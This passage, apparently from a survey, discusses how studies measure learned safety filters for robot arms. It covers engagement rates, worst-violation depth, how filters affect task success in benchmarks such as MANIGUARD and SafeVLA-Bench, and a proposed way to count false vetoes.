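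In a safe failure, the robot may simply have done nothing. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore also reports the engagement rate, the share of runs in which the arm touches an object relevant to the task. The overall violation rate is the engagement rate multiplied by the violation rate among engaged runs. A robot that engages in 20% of runs and violates a rule in half of those has an overall violation rate of 10%, the same as a robot that engages in every run and violates a rule in 10% of them.

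*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores the depth of the worst violation instead of adding up cost over time. A gripper that goes 1 cm into a forbidden area for 50 steps has the same total as one that goes 10 cm in for five steps, but the second may do much more damage.

In most studies that report interventions, success and violations together, learned filters reduced violations, but their effect on success varied. Success fell sharply in Safe Grab and Safe Wipe, whereas UNISafe raised safe success with both policies in Seo and colleagues' block-pulling task. In another of Tabbara and colleagues' tasks, an arm had to stack three blocks in a given order, but its controller always reached for the wrong block first. The general filter overrode 19% of steps and raised success from 0% to 48%.

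The disagreement probably comes partly from how the tasks define success. Picking up the wrong block or toppling the stack ruins the task, so preventing these violations also helps the robot succeed. In Safe Grab, the robot can knock over a bottle and still place its block, so even a correct veto can lower the success rate.

None of these scores counts false vetoes directly. To count them, researchers could save the simulator's state at each veto, execute the refused action and continue with the filter on, repeating this many times where chance affects the outcome.
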